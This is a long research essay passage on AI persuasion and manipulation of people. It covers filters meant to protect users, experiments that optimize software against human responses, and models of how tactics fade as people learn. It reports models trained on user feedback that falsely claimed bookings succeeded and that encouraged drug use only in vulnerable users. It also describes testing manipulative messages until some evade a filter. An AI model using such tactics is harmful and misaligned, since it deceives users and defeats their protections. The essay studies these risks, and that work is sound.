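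Christiano also gave a more formal argument for the case where the AI acts on its user's behalf. Let *X* be the judgement the user would reach after ideal reflection, *X*′ the judgement they actually reach, and *X*″ the AI's best estimate of *X*, which guides what it does. The attacker sends a message *M* to distort *X*′, hoping to shift *X*″ too. Suppose the AI has all the attacker's information, *I*. Its estimate after the user reacts is *X*″ = E[*X* | *I*, *M*, *X*′]. Averaged over the reactions that both sides expect, this equals E[*X* | *I*, *M*], which equals E[*X* | *I*] because the attacker had no extra information about *X* to put in the message. So the attacker can't predictably push the AI's estimate in any direction.

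For example, Anna's AI might predict that she would rate the fund at 50 out of 100 without the message and at 70 after reading it. If she rates it at 70, the AI has learned nothing new about the fund. If she rates it at 60, the AI should lower its estimate of the fund, even though Anna's has risen.

This protects Anna's savings but not her opinion. It also requires an AI that will sometimes act against what its user has just told it, which may be hard to combine with leaving the user in control. Christiano acknowledged that a real AI would have to defer to its user in some way other than simply treating the user's opinion as evidence, and that nobody has defined ideal reflection.

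### Making attacks expensive

Christiano expected filters to provide only a minority of the defence. People would ignore most messages from strangers, as many already do, because there would be far too many to read. Attackers would also struggle to show people anything uninvited. Christiano compared messages to bullets, which rarely hit people in places where the state or private security keeps watch and holds anyone who causes harm responsible.

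Anyone who wanted others to read their messages would normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. This could work even if filters rarely caught anyone. Suppose a manipulative message earns its sender $1 on average, and the victim's software can prove the manipulation 2% of the time. The sender will then lose money on average if they forfeit a deposit of more than $50 for each proven case. If the same system wrongly punished honest senders once in a thousand messages, a $50 deposit would cost them about five cents a message. A record of manipulation would also make it harder for a sender to reach people. But none of these measures would deter manipulation that nobody discovers.

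The protection would also be uneven. Christiano expected some people to be much more careful than others, as they are with computer security, and thought the people easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future for a while. They might regain it later through governments that still cared about their welfare. This large loss would probably fall on many of the people whom scams and chatbots already harm.

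Christiano doubted that society would manage all this. The problem did not seem especially hard to him in principle, but he thought it "may be too hard for civilization to cope with". He compared it to computer security, where engineers know how to prevent many common break-ins but organisations keep suffering them, often because somebody has not installed an update.

### Conversations with no detectable error

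Dai's main objection concerned conversations about values. Suppose Dai told an AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began spreading it. The AI would avoid anything a filter was likely to flag. Dai asked how a filter could tell this apart from two friends discussing ethics, and requested a concrete example of a warning the filter might give.

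Christiano thought this depended on the attack. If a message contained a false claim, or would predictably lead to a false inference, the AI could explain the mistake. If it contained a threat, the AI could help him follow a policy he had chosen for threats. Dai replied that the attack might lead to a false conclusion in philosophy, where neither Christiano nor the AI could find the error because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth. Anna can eventually check her pension statement, but she will never have a comparable way to find out that she has adopted the wrong moral theory.

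Christiano suggested looking for a pattern across many messages. For example, the attacker's AI might think of ten replies a person could naturally give and always send the one that moves the listener furthest towards the ideology. Each reply would look innocent on its own, but together they would show a steady push. If natural replies move the listener by random amounts, as often away from the ideology as towards it, with a standard deviation of one unit, the best of ten will move them about 1.5 units towards it on average. A single shift of that size could easily be chance, but after 16 such replies the listener will have moved about 25 units, while random replies would rarely move anyone more than 8.

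An honest friend with a good case would also push steadily in one direction. Christiano accepted that the defender might be unable to tell an attacker from such a friend, because it sees only the reply the attacker sent and not the nine the attacker discarded. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depended on something that other people knew and the user and their AI did not. But that may be true of many serious conversations, since people often talk to others to learn from them.

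In a separate discussion, another AI safety researcher suggested to Dai that the AI could at least warn that an argument looked one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced the user of the opposite. Dai thought such warnings would apply to almost everything, and that asking the AI for counterarguments would be unsafe, because bad counterarguments can persuade people too. Friends might even stop sending their arguments, for fear that the user's AI would talk the user into the opposite view.

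This researcher was still far less worried than Dai, and estimated a roughly one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that solving AI persuasion would have prevented. One reason was that such a catastrophe would require AI to be better at persuading people than at defending them, or people to refuse the defence. The estimate rested on what the researcher called "very fake numbers", so it is mostly useful for showing how much the risk depends on whether defence can match attack.

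### Filters that steer moral change

Dai imagined filtering conversations about values with an AI that models the speaker. Christiano's AI would predict what Dai might naturally say and treat anything unusual as a possible sign that an AI had already manipulated Dai. But people change their minds in ways that nobody predicted. If this happened to Dai, Dai's own AI might warn that telling Christiano would raise suspicion and the risk of a block. Dai might then say nothing, and so might everyone else in the same position. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would think. A filter trained on respectable opinion in 1750, for example, might well have flagged early arguments against slavery.

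Such a mistake could be very hard to correct. Anyone who proposed a better filter would be asking others to change the software that protects them, which is also what an attacker would ask. Barnes worried that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful would probably lock in people's existing biases and assumptions. Barnes also thought that fear of manipulation might lead people to let themselves and their children see only material that matched their ideology.

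Christiano meant a different filter, one that judges a message by its likely effects rather than by whether the speaker seems to have changed. It would let through a surprising argument for a good conclusion. But this helps only if the software can identify which conclusions are good. Christiano agreed that the two filters would work in much the same way for the conversations Dai had in mind.

Dai feared that filters would freeze moral debate, but Christiano preferred to put off the hardest moral questions until after the period of rapid technological change. In the meantime, people could tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. Christiano worried more that people would not wait that long, and would instead keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI not to protect them.

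But waiting might damage trust. In another essay, Christiano considered two people who reflect separately so that neither can manipulate the other. He admitted that they might struggle to come back together, because either could have become hostile in the meantime. Dai thought small groups whose members trusted one another could still make progress, but could not share their insights with outsiders, who could not tell whether the members were sincere.

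### Four assumptions and one message

Christiano's defence relies on at least four assumptions, and the message about the pension fund could get past Anna's software if any one of them is false.

Anna's software has to predict her behaviour about as well as the fund's software does. If it is a year out of date, it may estimate a 6% chance that she moves her pension and let the message through. Even equal skill may not be enough because, as Christiano recognised, a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. If Anna's software misses one manipulative message in a hundred, and the fund can test a thousand on its own copy, the fund will find about ten that get through. Deposits won't discourage this testing, because the fund doesn't have to send the messages that fail. Anna may also be less prepared for the messages that reach her than someone who had dealt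 with them for years.

The software also has to act in Anna's interest. If its maker earns a commission from the fund, it may predict the 40% correctly and show her the message anyway. *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools from the research group Forethought, includes "guardian angels" that would warn people before they did something they might seriously regret. It also warns that similar tools could constrain or manipulate people's choices, and that platforms funded by advertising might resist independent filters that cost them revenue. Forethought has proposed tests to help people find the AI systems that best avoid bias, flattery and manipulation, which would make it easier to spot software that works against its users.

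But a filter can also work against its user's interests without anyone intending it. Every AI system in Christiano's story aims for results that look good to people, rather than for what they want. Such a system might still block crude propaganda, since people would be pleased to learn that it had, but it would have much less reason to warn Anna about a mistake she would never notice.

Skill and loyalty don't help if the software lacks facts that the fund has. Suppose the fund does close to new members on Friday, but reopens on Monday. Software with this information could tell Anna there was no hurry. Without it, the deadline looks like useful news, and a loyal assistant might even make sure she saw it in time. The fund may also have learned from thousands of earlier sales what persuades people who have just retired, and it has a strong reason to keep those results secret.

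Finally, the software has to tell manipulation from honest influence. Suppose it tells Anna about Monday, and she still wants to join because the salesman's sister is delighted. Learning from other people's experience is often sensible, but one happy customer is weak evidence about a pension. The software could mark the sentence about the sister and leave the choice to Anna. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes this kind of highlighting for persuasive but misleading sentences. The software would still need a way to decide which sentences to mark. Forethought's later proposals include asking people days afterwards whether something was worth their time, and learning from the answers. That should work well for clickbait, which people soon regret, but Anna might be pleased with her new fund for years before she compared its fees with anyone else's.

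## How fast does automated search find tactics that work on people?

Anna would hardly need a filter if the fund's software took ten years to find each new sales tactic. Nobody has measured this time (*F*) directly, but several research teams have optimized software against human responses, and their results give some idea of how much human data and time a search needs. The kind of tactic found also matters, because people probably have some resistance to a stronger version of a familiar tactic but may have none to a new one.

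### Practising on a model of people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports an early experiment that used simple games. In one, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, and a happy or sad face showed whether each choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but its goal was to make people choose one particular square as often as possible.

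The adversary needed far more training than people could provide. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to predict a player's next choice, using records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The adversary trained against this network for hundreds of thousands of steps. It then played against 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

Its main tactic was to reward the target square often at the start, until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw most of them. After that, an occasional reward was enough to keep the player on the target.

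In another game, people could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to pay back. A model based on data from 232 people was enough to train an adversary that repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, as swindlers have long done. The effects were not always large. In a test of attention, where the adversary could only change the order of the symbols people saw, it raised their average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7.

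Practising on live people would have been expensive and slow for the researchers. Barnes estimates that $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute chats, or about $3.33 each. Suppose a search tries a million messages and tests each on 100 people, because one person's response is weak evidence. Those 100 million chats would cost about $333 million and take 10,000 people seven months at eight hours a day. A model of people could score the same million messages for the price of the computing. Companies with many users avoid part of this cost because their users respond for free, as Cursor's do. But they still have to wait for the responses, and bad messages may drive customers away.

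A model removes these limits but adds error. The adversary got the neural network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real players, although the two groups of people may also have differed. A less accurate model would have reduced the adversary's success much more. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm, then tested on the model of human players, succeeded only 58.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

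The error may also grow as the search improves. An adversary tries to create situations that are rare in ordinary play, and the model may predict poorly in them because it was trained on few examples. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the results on people, retraining the model on the new data and repeating this until it works. The search would then need people only for occasional checks.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

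A similar approach can change political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British participants, counting people again if they returned for a later experiment. One of 19 language models tried to persuade each participant on one of 707 political issues, in a conversation averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

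The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then used this reward model to choose the persuader's replies. Suppose a participant objects that nationalising the railways would cost too much. The persuader drafts at least 12 replies, perhaps one with figures on fares abroad and another with a story about a commuter. The reward model might predict a shift of five points from the figures and two from the story. The software sends the draft with the highest predicted shift and repeats the process when the participant answers.

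This selection raised the average shift in opinion from 7.3 points to about 9.6 on two versions of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download and retrain. On commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it added only about 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, possibly because their drafts were too similar. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference. The largest gain from any post-training (training after a model's initial training on text) was 51%.

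Ordinary product updates can also make a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI trained the two versions, so they cannot tell whether anyone intended the increase.

Choosing among drafts gives quick gains at first and much slower ones later. Suppose the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those effects. The highest-scoring of 12 drafts would then beat an average one by about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.6 if the scores were perfect. To gain 1.6 points with the imperfect scores, the persuader would have to write about 1,000 drafts. Searching through more drafts therefore achieves little unless the persuader also has a better model of people or more varied drafts.

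At $20 an hour, the human data, 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each, would cost about $170,000, less than 0.2% of Barnes's $100 million budget. All three experiments, including the collection of this data, took just over five months.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The same experiments compared eight sets of instructions for the AI doing the persuading. The most effective set told the AI to provide facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values, or listening at length before arguing, worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

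Persuasive conversations contained more checkable claims. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The reward model also led the Llama models to make about one more claim per conversation.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about two percentage points. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

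The false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more that was false but was no more persuasive. The false claims still make it harder to say whether this tactic is an exploit. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made about 22 claims, of which six or seven were false. Someone who changed their mind because there seemed to be so much evidence might well object on learning this.

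This advantage over people is recent. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, although the results varied widely. Within a year, newer models with better instructions were clearly ahead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instructed several AI systems to provide information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier experiments. They compared the systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

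The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. These debaters then made 54% more claims but became only about one point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. When it had to write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters (some 50 words every 90 seconds), it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

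So the AI mostly won by doing more of what debaters already do. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who learned not to be impressed by a large number of claims would be harder for any such system to persuade. But the participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### How much of the effect lasts

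A tactic that changes opinions for only an hour may still affect a purchase or a vote, but it does less to change long-term beliefs. In the 2024–25 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

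A separate experiment found the same pattern in donations. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation, and those who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a professional canvasser. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

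People drifted back towards their old opinions, but this fading is not adaptation. They may not have learned anything about the tactic, and the same conversation could work just as well a second time. A persuader who wants a lasting change may have to keep returning, which would give people more chances to learn, if they learn from these conversations.

### Searching without asking anyone new

Some searches need no new human responses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to please users simulated by language models. In each round, the model held many conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then trained the model to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

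In one setting, users wanted to book things such as flights, but the booking software always failed and the users could not see this. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then repeated the training with a second AI that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies but led the model to a subtler tactic, which took no human time to find. It learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

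Another setting imitated therapy. Most simulated users gave good ratings for sensible advice, but 2% gave them when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and past, and to encourage harmful habits only in them. In real life, such a tactic could take a long time to become widely known, because the other 98% of users would never encounter it.

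The speed of this search is weak evidence of how quickly a search would find weaknesses in real people, because the researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users. They ruled out real users as too expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which people checked AI answers, is better evidence that such training can mislead real people. The lie about bookings is fairly realistic, since customers rarely see what booking software does, although a real traveller would discover it at the airport.

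Records of past human behaviour avoid the problem of invented weaknesses. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used the results of headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. They showed a small language model pairs of headlines for the same article and asked which one it would click. In 53.7% of cases, it picked the one that readers had clicked more often, which is little better than chance. After training on readers' clicks on about 7,500 sets of headlines, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable commercial model, reached 72.1% without this training.

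Training this model and three variants took four hours in total on one computer with an Apple M5 Max chip. The human data took much longer to produce, but Upworthy's readers had supplied it years earlier while browsing. The model learned from tests that started before October 2014 and still predicted the results of tests up to the following April, so readers' preferences cannot have changed much in those months.

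The experiment also shows how a poor model of people could mislead a search. Before training, the model tended to rank headlines with a question mark higher, although readers clicked them less, so anyone who used it to choose headlines would have chosen too many with question marks.

This model predicts which headline will win but doesn't write headlines. Someone could have a complete search within a day by combining it with a program that drafts hundreds of headlines and using it to pick among them, as the reward model picked replies. It would pick winners less accurately than the 86.5% measured in the test, because the test used only pairs with a clear winner and readers have changed since 2015. The method also doesn't work for everything. When Jung and An trained the model to predict which of two short videos a person would watch for longer, it did little better than chance.

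### New tactics and stronger old ones

Most of these searches found tactics that an experienced salesman would recognise, such as building trust before betraying it, overwhelming people with facts, or lying about something the customer cannot check. The best candidate for a new tactic comes from the game with two squares. Some simulated players tended to return to the target square right after an unrewarded try at the other one, a habit that few people would notice in themselves. The adversary put the other square's rewards on exactly the turns when these players went back to the target, so they missed them.

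There is thus good evidence that a search can strengthen known tactics within hours or months, but very little that it can find new ones so quickly. The researchers' search methods may partly explain this. The reward model could only select from replies a language model would write anyway, and language models learn largely from human text. The researchers also looked mainly for strategies they could already describe. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models, so some of the rest could come from tactics nobody has identified.

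Existing methods were also poor at finding tactics that unfold slowly, like Kokotajlo's imagined conversation about machine consciousness. Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves.

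If searches mostly strengthen known tactics, people will have fewer new things to learn than the argument about speed implies. But knowing about a tactic may not be enough to resist it. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 claims per conversation, and a typical conversation in that study lasted 14 minutes, or about 23 seconds per claim. Someone who knew that persuaders often pile up facts would still have had no time to check them. Their only protection would have been to give little weight to claims they had not checked, including true ones.

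## How does a tactic lose force as more people meet it?

When people learn to discount long strings of unchecked facts, that tactic becomes less useful to the next persuader. Many tactics probably work less well the more common they are among the messages people meet, a pattern called frequency dependence. Biologists have studied the same pattern in animals for decades, and their examples suggest which tactics should fade quickly and which might last.

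### Harmless snakes that look deadly

In Batesian mimicry, harmless animals look like dangerous ones, so predators leave them alone. This protection should weaken as the harmless animals become more common, because a predator that attacks an animal with that appearance is then more likely to get a meal instead of a deadly bite.

The biologist David Pfennig and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the dangerous species is absent. Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* describes how they built 1,200 life-size model snakes, based on the deadly coral snake and a harmless species with similar rings. Pfennig (2016) reports that predators avoided the ringed models only where coral snakes live. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) explains that predators can inherit this caution without being bitten. The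 experiment therefore provides little evidence of how fast an individual learns.

Mimics can also be safe when they are common. Pfennig describes a survey of snakes across the Americas that found up to six times as many mimic species as coral snake species in the same place. The survey counted species rather than individual snakes, but biologists had long expected mimics to be rarer than the snakes they copy. Mimics can probably be this common because coral snakes are extremely dangerous. If the harm from one bite outweighs the benefit of a thousand meals, a predator gains from attacking ringed snakes only when harmless ones outnumber coral snakes by more than a thousand to one.

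People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) asked participants to tell harmful items from harmless imitations. Participants who mistook a harmful item for a harmless one received either a mild electric shock or just a vibration. Poor imitations did better when the penalty was a shock.

This may help explain why some exploits last. A fake message from a bank imitates something people need to read, so it could keep working even if most messages that appeared to come from banks were fake. A headline that promises a shocking secret lacks this advantage, because readers lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

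How a tactic loses force also depends on whether it imitates something. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, discuss damselflies, some of whose females look like males and may avoid unwanted mating that way. If males mistake these females for other males, the disguise works best when real males greatly outnumber the disguised females. Males might instead learn to look for the most common kind of female, in which case any rare appearance would help, whether or not it looked male.

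A confident but wrong answer from a chatbot is like the disguised female, because it benefits from all the confident answers that are right. People have good reason to check confident answers when one in three is wrong, but hardly anyone will bother when a better model gets only one in a hundred wrong, so each remaining error is more likely to be believed. An exploit can therefore become both rarer and more effective without anyone searching for a better one.

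### Left-handers and the value of surprise

Left-handedness in fighting is the usual human example of an advantage that comes from being rare. Most people are right-handed, so fighters get plenty of practice against right-handers and little against left-handers.

Faurie and Raymond (2005), in *Handedness, homicide and negative frequency-dependent selection*, proposed that this advantage helps explain why left-handedness survives. Among the traditional societies they compared, left-handers made up 3% of people in the most peaceful and 27% in the most violent. ABC News' *The Left-Handed Advantage* reports that the 27% came from the Eipo of Indonesia. But when Schaafsma, Geuze and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation between Handedness Indices and Reproductive Success in a Non-Industrial Society*, watched 373 Eipo adults perform tasks such as throwing a stone and cutting with a machete, only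 ten preferred their left hand. Replacing the 27% with less than 3% would badly weaken the correlation between left-handedness and violence.

The evidence from sport is better, though it doesn't clearly show that left-handed fighters have an advantage because they are rare. Richardson and Gilman (2019), in *Left-handedness is associated with greater fighting success in humans*, studied more than 13,800 professional fighters. A randomly chosen left-handed male boxer had a 52.4% chance of having a better record than a randomly chosen right-handed one. If rarity were the cause, left-handers should have had a larger advantage among female boxers, where they were rarer. Their advantage was larger there, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that nobody had yet convincingly shown that the advantage depends on rarity.

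Elite fencing also casts doubt on whether surprise fully explains left-handers' advantage. *Prevalence of left-handers and their role in antagonistic sports* (Simon, Loffing and Frasnelli, 2025) found that 27% of the men in foil rankings from 2004 to 2023 were left-handed, compared with about 12% of men in general. In several events, left-handers were even more common near the top. Yet the best fencers meet left-handers most often and train against them. Ten of the twelve medal-winning teams in épée and foil at the 2024 Olympics had at least one left-hander to practise with. An advantage based only on surprise should probably shrink at that level, so left-handers may also be better at these sports for some other reason.

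There is direct evidence that practice makes an unfamiliar opponent easier to predict. Schorer, Loffing and colleagues (2012), in *Human handedness in interactive situations*, showed 30 handball novices videos of penalty throws, cut off before the outcome, and asked them to predict where the ball would go. Some novices then trained only on right-handed throws, some only on left-handed throws, and others on both. Those who trained on one side got better at predicting throws from that side. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people can learn to predict one unfamiliar opponent without learning much about a different one.

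Tennis players may have done this on a larger scale. *Left-Handedness in Professional and Amateur Tennis* (Loffing, Hagemann and Strauss, 2012) found that the number of left-handers among the ten best men fell between 1973 and 2011, and that left-handedness stopped improving a man's chance of a high ranking. The researchers suggest that professionals now train harder and study statistics on their opponents. Among amateurs in one German region, who have less opportunity to prepare, left-handers were still more common at higher levels.

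If this explanation is right, people can learn to resist a tactic before it becomes common by studying it. But the tennis professionals knew that left-handers existed and had a strong reason to prepare for them, while the target of a new exploit may not know it exists.

### What happened when stock-market patterns became public

Investors have a similarly strong reason to learn. Academics often publish patterns in past share prices, called anomalies, that seem to predict which shares will do well. A trader who uses an anomaly profits from prices that other investors got wrong, much as a persuader profits from people's mistakes.

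The finance professors David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 82 of these predictors from 68 studies. In an early version of their research, reported by Fortune (2012), the predictors lost about 35% of their strength after publication. McLean attributes this to investors reading the papers and trading on them, which moves prices closer to what the shares are worth and makes the strategy less profitable. Part of the decline might have happened anyway, because a pattern that looked strong in old data partly by luck will usually look weaker in new data.

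The decline was especially large for big companies whose shares are easy to trade, perhaps because investors could act on what they had read at little cost. Knowing about a tactic helps less when acting on that knowledge takes a lot of money or time. A customer who suspects that an insurer's chatbot is misleading them may still accept its answer if checking it would take all afternoon.

Markets also have an advantage that most people lack, because a few traders with enough money can correct a price for everyone, while someone who sees through a scam protects only themselves unless they tell others. If even traders left about two-thirds of an anomaly's strength intact, a published warning alone probably won't stop most tactics from working.

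### A simple model of awareness

A simple model shows how much word of mouth could matter. Marketing researchers use the same equation to describe how new products spread. Let *A* be the share of people who recognise a tactic, starting at zero. It grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = (*p* + *qA*)(1 − *A*)

Here *p* is the rate at which people learn from exposure and warnings, and *q* is the strength of word of mouth. The equation includes the factor (1 − *A*) because only people who don't yet recognise the tactic can learn about it. The model assumes that the tactic's force is also proportional to 1 − *A*, so the tactic has half its full force when half of people recognise it.

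As an invented example, suppose *p* is 0.02 per week and *q* is 0.4 per week. At first, people learn almost entirely from exposure and warnings, at a rate of 2% a week. Once half of people recognise the tactic, word of mouth adds another 20% a week, so the rest learn about eleven times faster than people did at the start. Half of people recognise the tactic after ln(2 + *q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*), or about 7.4 weeks.

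If nobody talks about the tactic, *q* is zero and the same point takes about 35 weeks. This could happen if an AI used a different tactic on each person. The benefit to the persuader depends on how long they keep each tactic before replacing it:

| Time before replacement | Average force with word of mouth (*q* = 0.4) | Average force without it (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 99% |
| 4 weeks | 93% | 96% |
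| 12 weeks | 61% | 89% |
| 52 weeks | 15% | 62% |

A persuader who can find a new tactic every week gains almost nothing by preventing people from talking, because each tactic is replaced before word of it spreads. Preventing talk makes a tactic about four times as effective for a persuader who needs a year to find one. Personalised messages may therefore matter most when really new tactics are hard to find, as they seem to have been in the experiments so far.

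Word of mouth also limits what a persuader can get from any one tactic. With these values, a tactic used forever would have the same total effect as 7.6 weeks of use at full force, compared with 50 weeks without word of mouth.

### How carry-over changes the result

In the table, people have to learn to recognise each new tactic from scratch. Suppose instead that some of the people who recognise one tactic also recognise the next, and that the persuader changes tactics every week. If half of them do, awareness halves at each change and then grows again for a week.

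While few people recognise the tactics, a week of word of mouth multiplies awareness by about 1.46. If less than about 68% of awareness carries over when the tactic changes, each change removes more awareness than a week of talking adds, and awareness stays above zero only because a few people keep learning for themselves. If more carries over, awareness builds up from one tactic to the next.

If half the people who recognise one tactic also recognise the next (50% carry-over), awareness eventually settles at a level that leaves each new tactic with about 94% of its force on average. This falls to 51% with 80% carry-over and to 25% with 90%. With 100% carry-over, a year of new tactics would be no more effective than a single tactic kept all year.

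So people can win this race even if they need much longer than a week to learn about any one tactic, but a faster search makes it harder. Awareness can build up with a carry-over of only about 22% if the persuader changes tactics every four weeks, but it needs about 95% if they change every day.

This assumption about learning is more pessimistic than the one in the earlier examples, where each lesson permanently weakened all later tactics. Here, a lesson that helps people resist the next tactic may be useless several tactics later. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether people learn a general habit, such as checking who sent a message, or only what one trick looks like.

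### Why a persuader might keep a tactic rare

A persuader who can't find new tactics quickly might try to make an old one last by using it less. In the model, this usually shrinks the audience by more than it extends the tactic's life. Suppose the persuader approaches only a tenth of people each week, so that *p* falls to 0.002, but those who recognise the tactic talk about it as much as before. Half of people will then recognise it after about 13 weeks instead of 7.4, so the tactic lasts less than twice as long, while the weekly audience falls by nine-tenths.

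Rarity helps the persuader more if it also reduces talk about the tactic. If *q* fell by nine-tenths too, the tactic would last ten times as long, which would only offset the smaller audience. To gain overall, the persuader would also have to choose better targets or give people even less to talk about.

People also have less reason to learn to resist a tactic they rarely meet. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one species can lead to a counter-adaptation in another, as with cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks. They suggested that the side under more pressure may evolve faster, and called this the life–dinner principle because a rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. By this reasoning, people should learn to resist clickbait later than scams that take their savings. Clickbait wastes only a few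 seconds of a reader's time, but the publisher's income may depend on it.

The rarity of attacks can easily outweigh this difference in stakes, as McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) found in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*. In their model, *N*<sub>y</sub> predators each make *a* attacks in a given time on *N*<sub>x</sub> prey, so each prey animal faces an average of *aN*<sub>y</sub>/*N*<sub>x</sub> attacks. If prey greatly outnumber predators, most prey die of something else, and getting better at escaping does little to lengthen their lives. The predators still depend on hunting and remain under pressure to improve. A scammer likewise practises every day, while any one person may meet that scam once in ten years. Unlike the prey in this model, however, people can learn from a warning about something they have never met.

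### Emails that only the right people answer

Some persuaders want most people to recognise what they are doing. Emails that offer a share of a stolen fortune often say they come from Nigeria, even though this is the best-known sign of the scam. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley suggests that this helps the scammer by putting most people off replying. Sending emails costs almost nothing, and the main expense is dealing with people who reply but realise it is a scam before paying, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains. If most people find the email ridiculous and ignore it, the scammer wastes less time on them.

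Suppose a scammer sends a million emails, handling each reply costs $20, and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible email gets 10,000 replies and 50 victims, so it brings in $100,000 but costs $200,000 to handle. An absurd email gets only 200 replies and 30 victims, so it brings in $60,000 and costs $4,000. The scammer loses $100,000 with the plausible email but makes $56,000 with the absurd one, despite catching fewer people.

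Public awareness makes the word "Nigeria" a better filter, so the scam can survive long after most people have learned to recognise it. In the awareness model, a tactic that 99% of people recognise keeps 1% of its force, but that may be enough if the scammer can find the other 1% cheaply. Awareness can also protect some people who haven't learned to recognise the scam. Herley shows that as potential victims become scarcer, a scammer can profitably attack a much smaller share of them, because the rest are too expensive to find.

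Cheap AI could remove much of this protection. If a chatbot handled each reply for ten cents, the scammer would earn about $99,000 from the plausible email and about $60,000 from the absurd one. The scammer would no longer need to put off sceptical people and could use emails that are much harder to recognise.

Herley's explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may be copying an old format because it takes little effort, while others earn more from emails that never mention Nigeria. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* calls the argument circular and points out that some victims stay confident even after warnings from friends, family and banks.

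An optimizer could reach the same result without planning to avoid sceptics. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged harmful habits only in the few simulated users who rewarded this.

### What researchers have measured in people

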